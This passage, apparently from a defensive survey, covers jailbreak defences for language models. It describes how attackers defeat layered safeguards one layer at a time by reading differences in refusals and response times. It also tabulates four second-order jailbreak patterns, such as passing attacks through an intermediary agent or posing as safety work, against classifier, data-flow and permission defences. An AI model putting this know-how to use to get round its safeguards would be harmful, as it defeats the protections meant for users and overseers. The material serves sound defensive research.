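The example suggests using several defences together, since each covers something the others miss. But *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) and *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* both report that researchers have defeated layered safeguards.

McKenzie and colleagues advise developers to make every refusal look the same and to run each request through all the layers even after one has flagged it, so that neither the refusal nor the response time reveals which layer blocked the request. Attackers who knew that could defeat the layers one at a time, much as a three-digit lock with 1,000 combinations would take at most 30 tries to open if it clicked at each correct digit. The researchers also recommend restricting access to the safeguard models and closely related models, and training the safeguards on private data, so that outsiders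 can't practise on a similar system. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* adds that developers shouldn't argue that a product is safe because jailbreaking makes the model less competent.

The table pairs each of the four patterns of second-order jailbreak with each of the three kinds of defence. "Untested" means that there seems to be no published measurement of that combination. Most of the untested combinations are in the columns for data-flow tracking and permissions, because researchers have tested those defences mainly against text from outsiders. In two of the patterns, the attacker is usually the user, and a system like CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted.

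| Pattern | Trained classifiers and probes | Data-flow tracking | Permission limits and human approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing through an intermediary | Untested across agents. In ordinary injection tests on one agent, PIGuard stopped fixed attacks but not all adaptive ones | Measured to help: Peters-Gill and colleagues cut attacks from 12.9% to 0.0% | Measured to help in one small test: Lupinacci and colleagues' attack through a colleague failed when the tool was narrow, but worked when the tool could run other programs. Human approval is untested |
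| Writing jailbreaks | Measured to help, but only in tests of ordinary jailbreaks | Untested | Untested |
| Posing as safety work | Measured to help when Unit 42 filtered prompts and responses; measured to fail when Lin and colleagues filtered only prompts, for papers about defences | Untested | Untested |
| Turning a defensive instruction or judge | Untested for trained classifiers. Deep and colleagues measured a benefit from a fixed program that checks the output | Untested | Untested |
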